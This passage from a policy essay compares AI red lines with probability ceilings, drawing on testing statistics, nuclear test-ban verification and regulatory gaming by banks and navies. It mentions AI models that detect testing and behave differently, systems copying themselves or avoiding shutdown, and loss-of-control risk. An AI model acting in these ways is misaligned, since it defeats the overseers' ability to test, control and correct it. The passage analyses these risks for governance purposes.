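A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so a regulator would need about 4.7 million trials, instead of three million, to show a failure rate of at most one in a million.

These bounds apply to each trial, whereas a ceiling applies to a year. If a model performs ten million tasks a day, a failure rate of one in a million per task allows ten failures a day. Nobody can run a trial in which failure means extinction, so tests can only cover an earlier step, such as a system copying itself. Somebody then has to estimate how often that step would lead to catastrophe.

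The rule of three also assumes that the trials are representative of real use and independent of one another. AI tests rarely meet either condition. Jackson and colleagues point out that most evaluations use controlled, simplified settings so that other researchers can repeat them, while real attackers adapt, and they combine a model with other tools and people. Some models can also detect that they are being tested, and if they then behave differently, the results don't show how they will behave after release.

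Attackers' prompts are not a random sample either, so the OECD.AI essay calls for safe behaviour in response to "essentially all human inputs". Testing a sample of inputs cannot establish that a system meets this standard.

Independence fails when many trials are versions of the same scenario. Suppose the regulator writes 1,000 test scenarios and generates 3,000 slightly different versions of each. That makes three million trials, but if the model handles every version of a scenario in the same way, only 1,000 of them are independent. The upper bound is then three in 1,000, which is 3,000 times higher than it appears.

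Better tests would help, and Jackson and colleagues welcome the cyber ranges of the UK's AI Security Institute, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out an open-ended attack. But a realistic attack takes longer to set up and run than a multiple-choice question, so evaluators can usually run fewer trials when the tests are more realistic.

### Why very small calculated probabilities mislead

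Calculations can produce far lower failure probabilities than tests can. If a system has four safeguards that each fail one time in 100, and the failures are independent, all four fail together one time in 100 million. By this calculation, the developer has met Stuart Russell's ceiling.

The developer's argument could be wrong, however, and the earlier example of an assessor who was 99% sure of a safety argument showed how much that matters. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a general formula. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then P(X | A) is the figure that the calculation produces, and the full probability is

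P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the calculation gives one in 100 million, the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk would be one in 1,000 if it were. The true figure is then

0.999 × 10⁻⁸ + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁶

or about one in a million. That is 100 times the ceiling, and 99% of it comes from the possible flaw. The example in *Probing the Improbable* starts from a calculated risk of one in a billion and ends in almost the same place. Once a calculated risk is this low, lowering it further achieves next to nothing.

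The chance of a flaw in a developer's analysis may be higher than one in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, even though they have every reason to be careful. Neither figure comes from AI risk analysis, but there is no reason to expect a newer field with less data to do better.

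When the calculated risk is one in 100 million, doubt about the argument behind it nearly always raises the estimate, because almost any other value is higher. For ordinary probabilities, Ord and colleagues accept that a flaw in the argument might just as easily mean the true risk is lower.

A second safety argument helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. If each has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, both are flawed one time in a million, and the contribution from flaws falls to one in a billion, well under Russell's ceiling. But two safety arguments about the same model will probably rely on some of the same tests and the same ideas about how such models work. If the second is flawed in even one in ten of the cases where the first is, the contribution is one in ten million, ten times the ceiling.

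Ord and colleagues distinguish three places where an argument can go wrong: the background theory, the model built from it and the calculation. A foreign inspector could recheck the calculation in an afternoon and might find gaps in the model within weeks. The theory is the hardest part to check, and for frontier AI it is the weakest, because researchers do not have a good account of why these systems fail.

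A developer who argues that a system could never cross a red line faces the same difficulty, but an inspector who finds an unapproved copy on a server does not.

### Two ways to produce an estimate

Jackson and colleagues compare two current methods of estimating AI risk. In the scenario-based method, which Murray and colleagues published in 2025, analysts first choose representative attacks according to who attacks whom and how. They break each attack into steps and use historical data to estimate how often people would attempt it without AI, how likely each step would be to succeed and how much damage would follow. Experts then look at a model's test scores and judge how much the model would change each estimate. A computer draws thousands of values from the experts' ranges to produce a range for the annual damage.

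Suppose criminals attempt 200 attacks a year on hospitals, and each attack has five steps, each with a 40% chance of success. All five steps succeed in 0.4⁵, or about 1%, of attacks, which is about two a year. If an AI model raises the chance for each step to 50%, about 3.1% of attacks succeed, or about six a year. An inspector who thought 45% was more realistic would expect fewer than four. A disagreement of five percentage points, which no available evidence could settle, therefore changes the expected number of successful attacks by more than a third.

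Most current risk models also treat the steps as independent. Jackson and colleagues think this is rarely justified, because an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably good at hiding it too. Suppose analysts think an AI system is equally likely to give attackers a 20% or a 60% chance of success at each of five steps. If they average the two and treat the steps as independent, they get an overall chance of 0.4⁵, or 1%. But if the system is either weak at every step or strong at every step, the right answer is the average of 0.2⁵ and 0.6⁵, which is 3.9%, almost four times as high.

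The other method, the Bayesian network that Jackson and colleagues propose for setting cyber thresholds, represents such connections directly. Its factors might include the model's skill at writing code, which affects several steps of an attack, and the quality of the target's defences. An inspector can see which assumption produced which part of the answer.

In a basic Bayesian network, a factor that depends on ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 separate probabilities, and experts would have to supply most of them. Standard networks also cannot represent feedback, such as attackers changing tactics after defenders respond.

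### What the workshop left open

The comparison of these methods drew on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Several of the problems they raised are especially difficult for a probability ceiling.

The most serious problem is that a model covers only the scenarios its builders thought of, so its total is often a lower bound on the risk. A lower bound is good enough for deciding which safeguard to improve first, but a regulator enforcing a ceiling needs an upper bound, which adding up known dangers cannot provide.

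Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that the main obstacle is that nobody can list the possible AI catastrophes, and a probability needs a defined set of events to apply to. A drug regulator, by contrast, knows what liver damage is even before knowing how often a new medicine causes it. They propose that one group write detailed catastrophe scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate the likelihood and cost of each. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In 2024 a federal programme asked them to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb that spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. Repeating the proposed exercise for AI would identify dangers nobody had imagined before, though nobody would know how many remained.

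People who draft red lines can also forbid only what they think of. But once they have chosen a line, an inspector can check it without a complete list of catastrophes.

Estimates also can't be checked against past events. Insurers can compare a flood model with past floods, but no AI catastrophe has happened, and the estimates are meant to help prevent one. The workshop's participants suggested checking parts of a model instead. In an uplift study, for example, researchers give novices access to an AI system and measure how much better they do at a hacking task. The result can correct one of the many numbers in the model. As AI spreads, such studies may become the only way to measure how much it helps attackers, because few real attackers will work without it.

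Experts have to fill the gaps, and few people know both AI and a field such as biological weapons well enough. Some researchers use language models as simulated experts. Participants were interested in this because it is cheap, but some were wary. Jackson and colleagues see a risk of circularity when AI systems help estimate the danger from AI systems.

The workshop favoured running several models and comparing them, as climate scientists do. Two models might give very different estimates of the expected damage and still rank three safeguards in the same order, which participants regarded as a good sign. But a probability ceiling depends on the absolute number, where the models' estimates are least likely to match.

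An international inspector would also need to see the inputs to a risk estimate. Participants wanted developers to share the general structure of their risk models widely but to restrict detailed scenarios and figures to trusted bodies, since these could help an attacker. A rival government might therefore have to accept an estimate without seeing the numbers behind it.

### Forecasters who stayed apart

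*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues for the Forecasting Research Institute, tested whether more discussion would bring estimates closer together. In April and May 2023, 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it spent eight weeks reading background material, debating and looking for the evidence that would change their minds. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters" with strong records on general questions, and all the concerned participants were experts in relevant fields. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

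They forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts attributed the change to the attention AI risk received after the release of GPT-4, so the debate does not account for all of even this small movement. Misunderstanding is a poor explanation for the gap between the groups, since each could summarise the other's arguments. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would surpass people at almost all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments, whereas the concerned group started from the observation that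 many species died out after a more intelligent one arrived.

Rosenberg and colleagues chose participants for their disagreement, so the size of the gap between them doesn't show how much experts disagree in general. The participants' failure to converge is more informative, because an international panel of assessors would probably include people from both sides and have less time for each question.

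How much this disagreement matters depends on the ceiling. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the sceptics' final median is about one in 65,000 a year and the concerned group's is about one in 350. Under a ceiling of one in 1,000 a year, the sceptics would allow AI development to continue and the concerned group would stop it. Both estimates exceed Russell's ceiling of one in 100 million a year, the sceptics' by a factor of about 1,500, so under that limit the two groups would reach the same verdict.

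One of the best questions the participants found for narrowing the gap was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. That question is close to a red line, but Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that its answer would close only about 5% of the gap for a typical pair of opponents. The two groups could agree on what counts as finding such an ability and still disagree widely about the risk of catastrophe.

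### A cap and a ban on nuclear tests

Governments have tried both a numerical limit and a prohibition on underground nuclear tests. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test anything larger than 150 kilotons, about ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. Seismic stations around the world could easily detect an explosion that big, so the two sides argued only about its size.

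*The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) explains why American analysts overestimated the size of Soviet nuclear tests. The analysts converted seismic waves into kilotons with a formula based mainly on explosions in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the energy. The rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits waves better, so the formula gave yields that were too high. Americans had seen the same effect in 1965, when an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska looked like one of 300 kilotons.

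In 1977 a US scientific panel agreed that the formula needed a correction, but recommended only about half of what the data suggested, to make sure it didn't underestimate Soviet tests. The corrected formula gave something like an upper bound instead of a best estimate, so legal tests near the limit could look like violations, and from 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" breaches. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) treated the violations as real. In *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, Evernden and Marsh (1987) called the claims of cheating incorrect and blamed them on the failure to allow for geology.

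Random error would have caused trouble even with the right correction. The United States estimated that its measurements were uncertain by a factor of two, meaning that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A country that tested exactly at the 150-kiloton limit would therefore appear to exceed it about half the time. The treaty allowed for one or two slight, unintended breaches a year, a provision officials called the "whoops" clause.

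American officials preferred a method that measured the shock wave with a cable buried near the bomb. When Soviet scientists came to Nevada in 1988 to observe it, the cable measurement reportedly gave a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons for an American test, which was over the limit. Soviet seismic stations, using the method Washington distrusted, estimated the yield at 140 kilotons. The State Department said the test complied.

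The dispute ended after the two sides measured each other's explosions and exchanged data on past ones. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, these joint experiments led to ratification in December 1990, 16 years after the signing. Van der Vink and Paine think the delay had less to do with seismology than with American officials who wanted to keep testing and used the uncertainty as an excuse. They clearly sympathise with a complete ban, but they document in persuasive detail how officials overstated the uncertainty. A ceiling on AI risk would involve far more uncertainty, and anyone who wanted an excuse could use it in the same way.

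The 1996 nuclear test ban set the limit on explosive yield at zero. Any nuclear explosion violates it, so proving a violation doesn't require estimating the yield, but inspectors have to find even the smallest explosions. The treaty's monitoring network can detect tests equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb's yield, and it detected all six tests that North Korea declared, according to CTBTO (2026), the organisation that runs the network.

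In February 2026 the United States accused China of a secret nuclear test on June 22, 2020. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* reports that an American official put its magnitude at about 2.75. The test-ban treaty organisation first said it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test on that date in 2020. Eleven days later it said its stations had recorded two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart, as JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) recounts. It could not determine their cause from that data alone. China denied the accusation, and an outside expert told NPR (2026) that nobody could really confirm or rule out a test. On September 30 the United States set off a chemical explosion underground to improve its detection of small nuclear ones, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving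 ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026).

Under the cap, everyone knew that a test had happened, but its size was disputed. The ban would avoid that dispute because any proven test would violate it, though a small test may never be proven.

A probability ceiling for AI would be harder to verify than the 150-kiloton cap. An explosion has a definite size, which scientists can measure in several ways. If their formula for estimating it is wrong, they can correct it by setting off explosions of known size. They can't calibrate an AI risk model this way, because nobody can create an AI catastrophe of known probability.

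Small violations of a red line on AI would be hard to detect, as they are under the nuclear test ban, and the problem may be worse for AI. A nuclear test too small to detect probably teaches its designers less than a large one, so the violations that escape notice tend to matter least. A single unapproved copy of an AI system could be just as hard to find and could make thousands more. A station in Kazakhstan recorded the 2020 tremors, according to Al Arabiya English's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026), so detecting them required no access to Chinese territory. An AI system copying itself inside a company's data centre would produce no such tremors, so foreign inspectors would have to rely on records that the company or its government agreed to show them.

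## How each kind of limit can be gamed

Instead of breaking a limit in secret, a state or company can often obey its wording and leave the danger in place. Under a red line, a developer can stop just short of what is forbidden, or argue that what it built doesn't fit the definition. Under a probability ceiling, it can leave the system unchanged and revise the assumptions behind the risk estimate until the estimate falls below the ceiling.

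### Bunching just below a line

Economists call a cluster of people or firms just on the favourable side of a legal threshold "bunching". They measure it by comparing the number just below the threshold with the number they would expect from the rest of the distribution. *Under the Radar* (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, 2018) measured bunching in Spain, where a special unit monitors the taxes of firms that report more than €6 million in annual revenue. More firms than expected reported revenue slightly below €6 million. The effect was stronger in industries whose sales leave a good paper trail, where closer monitoring works best, so the unit missed some of the firms it was best equipped to check.

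A spike like this is visible only because Spain has thousands of firms. There are perhaps a dozen frontier AI developers, too few to show one, so a regulator who finds a model just below a threshold cannot tell whether its developer put it there deliberately.

The best-known case among states is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited the total tonnage of their battleships and aircraft carriers, but they limited smaller warships only individually, to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns each. Few existing cruisers were that big, but all five navies began building cruisers of about that size with 8-inch guns, because a navy that built anything smaller risked meeting a stronger ship.

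The treaty's definition of tonnage also left out fuel and reserve water for the boilers, so a cruiser at sea weighed much more than its treaty figure. Some ships exceeded the limit even by that definition, including Japan's Myōkō class and Italy's Zara class.

In 1930 a further treaty set separate allowances for cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches. Japan had nearly used up its allowance, so it built four Mogami-class cruisers with 6.1-inch guns and designed them to take 8-inch turrets later. It installed those turrets in 1939 and 1940, after leaving the treaty system. Under the Washington treaty, the signatories still scrapped or cancelled dozens of battleships and battlecruisers, but competition moved to the ships that the treaty limited least.

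### Compute thresholds and token approvals

Developers can design around the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in the same way. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (a learned number) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. Its developer could then improve it in ways that add little to the count, such as letting it reason for longer before answering or training it on answers from a larger model. These are ordinary engineering choices, so a regulator would struggle to show that anyone made them to avoid the rule. The developer could also dispute what counts toward the threshold, such as the computation the larger model used to produce those answers.

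A fixed compute threshold gets weaker over time even if nobody tries to evade it. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. On that trend, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁵ operations two years later using an eighth of the computation. The leading companies train far above the threshold, so this matters mainly for the developers behind them.

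Companies can get around bans on "autonomous" action by making human approval a formality. Suppose a company's AI agents ask to make 2,400 copies of themselves a day, and one employee has to approve each request during an eight-hour shift. That leaves 12 seconds per request. Alternatively, a manager could sign one approval for the whole year. Both arrangements satisfy the rule "No AI system may copy itself without human approval", and a rule that a human must be "involved" in military decisions can be gamed the same way.

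Inspectors could look at how often the employee refuses requests. Someone who approves all 600,000 in a working year is probably not reviewing them. But a company that knows inspectors check this can tell the employee to refuse a few.

AI systems may also behave differently when tested than in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this possibility among the limitations of its evidence.

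### Banks that estimated their own risk

Large banks have long worked under something close to a probability ceiling. International rules let them estimate risk with their own models. These estimates determine how much capital (shareholders' money that can absorb losses) a bank must hold, so a lower estimate saves the bank money.

Germany introduced this system for loans in 2007, and banks moved their loan portfolios into it one at a time. Two banks lending to the same firm in the same year both had to estimate the probability that it would default within a year, but sometimes only one bank's estimate affected how much capital that bank needed. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, found that the estimates were 22% to 29% lower where they determined capital. If the banks had used actual default rates for all the loans under the new system, they would have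 needed €34.7 billion more capital, an increase of 76%.

Honest error is an unlikely explanation, because the banks charged similar or higher interest on the loans they reported as safer, which suggests that they knew about the risk. The gap was also larger for banks that were short of capital, and where the rules gave banks more discretion. *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) similarly found that, among banks that had lent jointly to the same borrowers, those with less capital reported lower risk.

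The German banks do not seem to have lowered their old estimates, since the estimated default probability of an existing loan did not change significantly when the loan moved into the new system. The models did worst on loans that banks issued after the reform. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. An AI developer could game a ceiling in the same way, without altering any figures, by concentrating on abilities that the approved risk model misses.

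Trading losses allow a more direct check because the outcome is known within days. Banks report a "value at risk", which is usually the loss they expect to exceed on only one trading day in 100. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so an accurate bank should exceed its figure an average of 0.63 times a quarter. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) covers 497 quarterly records from large American, European and Canadian banks between 2002 and 2013. Banks exceeded their figures an average of 0.54 times a quarter over the whole period, slightly below the expected rate, but 1.52 times a quarter during the crisis years of 2007 to 2009.

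The crisis surprised everyone, so that rise alone proves little. But the pattern held after Begley and colleagues allowed for shocks that hit all banks at once. When a bank's capital was one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) lower, its losses exceeded its own figure 1.17 more times in the next quarter. Banks therefore understated their risk more when they had less capital to absorb losses.

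### From one in 100 to one in 100,000

Default records limited how far the German banks could lower their estimates, since an estimate of zero would have looked absurd. With less data, estimates can differ much more. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the shuttle and its crew. Their answers ranged from about one in 100 to one in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers the lowest.

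At odds of one in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expect to lose only one. Feynman called this a "fantastic faith in the machinery" and pointed out that about one in 25 earlier rocket flights had failed. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or one in 68, close to what the engineers had told him.

Under a ceiling of one in 1,000 per flight, the shuttle would have passed on the managers' estimate of one in 100,000 and failed on the engineers' estimate of one in 100. The managers may have believed their estimate. Their programme made sense only if the shuttle was very safe, and there was too little evidence to force them to change their minds.

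AI developers are in a similar position, and they can adjust many parts of their estimates. Suppose a risk estimate multiplies eight factors, such as the number of likely attackers and the chance that each safeguard fails. Reducing every factor by a quarter cuts the estimate to about a tenth, because 0.75⁸ is about 0.1. If an inspector questioned any one of these changes, the developer could probably give a reasonable defence of it.

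### A baseline that keeps moving

A developer can also get a lower risk estimate by changing what it compares its model with. Many companies assess marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) consider this sensible in general, partly because added risk is easier to measure than total risk, but they are concerned about the choice of baseline. By October 2025, 13 organisations had published safety frameworks, at least six of which referred to risk relative to competitors' models.

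OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes such a clause. OpenAI may relax its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the rival had done so, acknowledge the change publicly and judge that overall risk would not meaningfully increase. It would also have to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These are real restrictions, but Williams and colleagues doubt that a company can confirm what a rival has done, because rivals keep many of their safeguards confidential. A company could also meet the last condition with safeguards only slightly stronger than the rival's, and if every company did this, all their safeguards would end up close to the weakest company's.

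Suppose each new model may raise the risk by up to 10% over the most dangerous model already available.

| Number of releases | Increase that the latest developer reports | Total risk compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.1 times |
| 10 | 10% | 2.6 times |
| 25 | 10% | 10.8 times |
| 50 | 10% | 117 times |

Every developer in the table complies. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns of this exponential growth when existing models serve as the baseline. Koessler and colleagues want any increase to be stated in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. Stating increases this way would slow the growth but not stop it.

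Some definitions make the problem worse. Meta's 2025 framework counts a model as critical only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". On a literal reading, if two equally dangerous models could each enable the same scenario, neither would count as critical, because the scenario could still occur with the other. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses marginal risk earlier in the process, as one test of which dangers a framework is most useful for. A danger that existing tools already pose might then receive little attention.

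Companies have a fair argument for comparing themselves with rivals. If a terrorist can already get help from a badly protected model, extra safeguards on a second model may protect nobody. Williams and colleagues reply that this holds only if the terrorist knows about the first model, can switch to it easily and gains nothing from using both. The argument also fails for accidents, which increase with the number of users, and for loss of control. If two models each have a 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%.

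A fixed baseline would prevent the drift. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* suggests 2023 technology as one possibility, and asks developers to state whether their baseline includes modern AI. Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons already uses a world with only the best models of 2023 as its baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses the risk without language models, and notes that loss of control has no such baseline, so all of that risk counts. But a fixed baseline becomes harder to measure every year, because people who work without AI become harder to find.

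### When each form is more exposed

Legal scholar Louis Kaplow's *Rules versus Standards* (1992) analyses when lawmakers should decide what a law requires before people act and when they should leave it to a judge afterwards. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, and "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard. A rule takes more work to write because someone has to find out in advance which speeds are dangerous, but a standard is harder to apply because every driver has to guess what it means and every court has to work it out again. Rules therefore suit conduct that is common and similar each time, and standards suit conduct that is rare and varied.

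A ban on unapproved copying is a rule, while a ban on "unduly" gaining power is a standard. A probability ceiling of one in 100 million works more like a standard, despite its exact number, because applying it requires someone to estimate the risk of a particular system using evidence that did not exist when the parties signed.

Kaplow was mostly concerned with cost, but the distinction between rules and standards also helps explain gaming. An evader can see exactly where a rule draws the line, and the drafters can respond only by amending it. A rule is most vulnerable to gaming when a developer can easily change what it measures without changing the danger, as with training compute. A standard is harder to plan around because the evader does not know how the judge will decide. It is most vulnerable when the judge is weak or depends on the evader for evidence, and under a ceiling the developer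 holds most of the evidence.

The number of cases also matters. AI agents could make millions of copies a year, which favours a rule about copying. There are only a few frontier training runs a year, each different and very expensive, so Kaplow's reasoning favours judging each one separately, as a ceiling does. Behn and colleagues' study of banks, however, concludes that sophisticated rules can backfire when regulators struggle to detect manipulation, and cites earlier theory that coarse rules may then do better. The study did not weigh the harm from under-reporting against the reform's benefits, such as extra lending. But detection is likely to be worse between rival states than it was between German banks and their supervisors, which is a strong reason to prefer coarse rules.

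### Buffers and purpose clauses

Drafters can set a line well short of the point where they think the danger starts. Developers will still bunch below the line, but at a less harmful level. Ziosi and colleagues report that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires such a safety margin, which must allow for tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities, improvements made after testing, and users who get around the safeguards. Companies' own thresholds often have no such margin.

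A buffer burdens safe systems, and drafters need some idea of where the danger begins to set one. When the limit is a ceiling, a buffer is also unfair to honest developers. Suppose a regulator suspects that developers understate their risk tenfold and makes the ceiling ten times stricter. An honest developer then has to be ten times safer than the regulator wants, while one that understates its risk tenfold only has to be as safe as the regulator wants.

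A purpose clause forbids arrangements that follow the wording of a rule but defeat its aim. Britain has had one for taxes since 2013. It lets the authorities cancel the tax benefit of a scheme that nobody could reasonably regard as reasonable, and an advisory panel gives its opinion on cases. A similar clause in an AI treaty would deal easily with a manager who approves a year of copying in advance, and fairly well with a developer who splits one training run into two.

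But a purpose clause turns part of a rule back into a standard. Honest developers would be less sure what the treaty allows, and someone would have to decide what its purpose was. In Britain, courts do this, but two rival governments would probably each interpret the purpose in favour of their own companies. "No copying without approval" would also lose some of the clarity that made it easy to agree on.

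### Independent estimators and penalties for bad forecasts

Outside assessors can help prevent self-serving estimates, but it matters who chooses and pays them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire outside auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, found that the auditors typically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. In a two-year experiment, a central fund paid some auditors a fixed fee, officials assigned them to factories at random, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. These auditors made far fewer false reports of compliance, and their factories cut pollution.

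This is good evidence that independence works when someone can recheck the measurement. Nobody can measure the probability of extinction to check an estimate, but a regulator could still test its assessors. For *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, researchers falsified three of twelve probabilities and the reasons given for those three, then sent all twelve to a cybersecurity expert for review. Regulators could routinely plant such errors to find out which assessors read closely.

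AI companies would have little to build on. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of twelve company frameworks a score of zero for internal audit. Qualified outside assessors are also scarce, and they might err towards caution, since they are more likely to be blamed for a disaster than for blocking a safe model.

Regulators can also penalise forecasts that turn out to be wrong, as they do with banks. A bank whose losses exceed its value-at-risk forecast five or more times in a year has to hold more capital, up to a third more at ten. Even with 250 trading days of data, a bank with accurate forecasts has about an 11% chance of a penalty, while a bank whose losses exceed its forecast three times as often as they should has about a 13% chance of escaping one.

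Penalties also come late, so a bank in trouble may accept a possible charge next year in return for relief today. The threshold itself creates another incentive to game the limit, because a bank just below it has much to lose from another breach, while one just above it has already incurred much of the penalty. Begley and colleagues found that banks just above the threshold had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as those just below it.

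The penalty would hardly deter developers from understating the risk of an AI catastrophe. A developer that reports a risk of one in 100 million a year when the true risk is one in 1,000 has a 99% chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe, and if one happens, there may be no court left to fine it. A regulator could instead make developers forecast smaller and more frequent events, such as how many times users will get past a safeguard next quarter, and fine them for large errors. That would expose careless forecasters fairly quickly. But developers could protect themselves by forecasting too many incidents or reporting too few, and a good record on small failures would be only weak evidence that a developer can accurately estimate the risk of a catastrophe.

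## What happens after a limit is crossed

Suppose inspectors prove that a country has broken an AI treaty that requires the other parties to stop selling chips to violators. Those parties then have to decide whether to follow through. Cutting off sales would cost their own chip makers billions of dollars and would not undo the breach. If the country expected them to hesitate, it had little reason to comply.

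### Why a threat may not be believed

Once someone has crossed a line, a leader can punish them only for the sake of what comes next. Let c be the cost of responding, f the value of deterring future violations, and a the price the leader pays for backing down. A leader who weighs only these will respond if

f + a > c

If a chip embargo would cost the country threatening it $50 billion and deterring future violations is worth $30 billion, backing down has to cost that country the equivalent of more than $20 billion for the threat to be believable. A harsher threat can be less believable. If a full trade embargo would cost $500 billion and provide only another $30 billion worth of deterrence, backing down has to cost the equivalent of more than $440 billion.

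After human extinction, f and a are both zero, because there is nobody left to deter and nobody to blame the leader. The same is mostly true if people permanently lose control of AI. Responding after an irreversible catastrophe has no value, so the limit must apply to something that happens before it.

In his 1966 book chapter *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling observed that nobody doubted American troops would defend California, but some French people doubted they would defend France. The Soviet Union might expect the United States to reconsider at the last moment and give it one more chance.

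Schelling's remedy was to make backing down impossible or extremely damaging. An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, so its enemy knows that advancing means a fight. Chiang Kai-shek did something similar when he moved many of his best troops to Quemoy, an island close to mainland China. They could hardly have left under fire, so he was committed to defending the island, and the United States probably was too.

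A treaty can make the response to a violation automatic. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, a complaint would bring back UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so Russia and China could not veto their return. Britain, France and Germany used this mechanism in August 2025. The sanctions returned a month later, but Russia and China refused to recognise them, so even an automatic penalty depends on governments to apply it. Software could carry out some responses without governments. In its Venice statement, IDAIS suggested automated checks that would shut down a model if it ran outside the environment in which its developer had shown it to be safe.

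The drawback of automatic penalties is that false alarms can trigger them. Suppose that in any year there is a 1% chance that a real violation triggers the penalty and a 5% chance that a mistaken report does. About five out of six penalties would then fall on a country that had done nothing wrong.

### Whether leaders pay for backing down

An audience cost is political scientists' term for the political damage a leader suffers by making a threat and then backing down. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models a crisis in which two leaders choose at each moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. Audience costs rise as the public confrontation continues, so the leader with the stronger domestic audience, typically the leader of a democracy, is less likely to back down. If this is right, a president's threat to punish any crossing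 of an AI red line is more believable when made in public.

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, searched crises since 1945 for audience costs, the domestic penalties leaders face for backing down from a threat, and found hardly any. Leaders usually avoided threats they couldn't back out of, and voters cared more about whether a policy was good than whether it matched an earlier statement. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that opposed using force punished a leader for not carrying out a threat.

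Even John F. Kennedy's warning over Cuba did not commit him to a specific response. On September 4, 1962, he said that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviet Union put offensive missiles there. After the United States found such missiles, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, pointed out that the government had said only that it would act, and that surveillance or a blockade might count. Kennedy privately regretted the warning, saying he should have said "that we don't care". But most Americans had wanted tougher action against Cuba before he gave it, so he would have been under pressure anyway.

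Survey experiments provide stronger evidence for audience costs. Michael Tomz found that people disapproved of hypothetical leaders who made empty threats, even after he allowed for their views on the policy itself. Snyder and Borghard suspect that a survey draws more attention to the broken threat than real news coverage would. In another experiment they describe, audience costs were much smaller when a president could cite new information that made backing down sensible.

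That last result is a problem for probability ceilings. If a developer exceeds a ceiling and a second team of analysts then produces a lower estimate, a president can cite that estimate as new information and do nothing. Such an excuse is harder to find when an AI system has copied itself without approval.

Snyder and Borghard looked only at threats made during military crises, not commitments made years earlier. A treaty might create stronger expectations, but their findings suggest that drafters should not rely on voters to enforce it.

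### Syria's chemical weapons

The best-known modern red line concerned Syria's civil war. On August 20, 2012, Barack Obama said that "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized" would cross a red line and change his calculus. He warned of enormous consequences but did not say what they would be. In June 2013 the White House concluded that Bashar al-Assad's government had used chemical weapons several times on a small scale, and it promised military support to the rebels.

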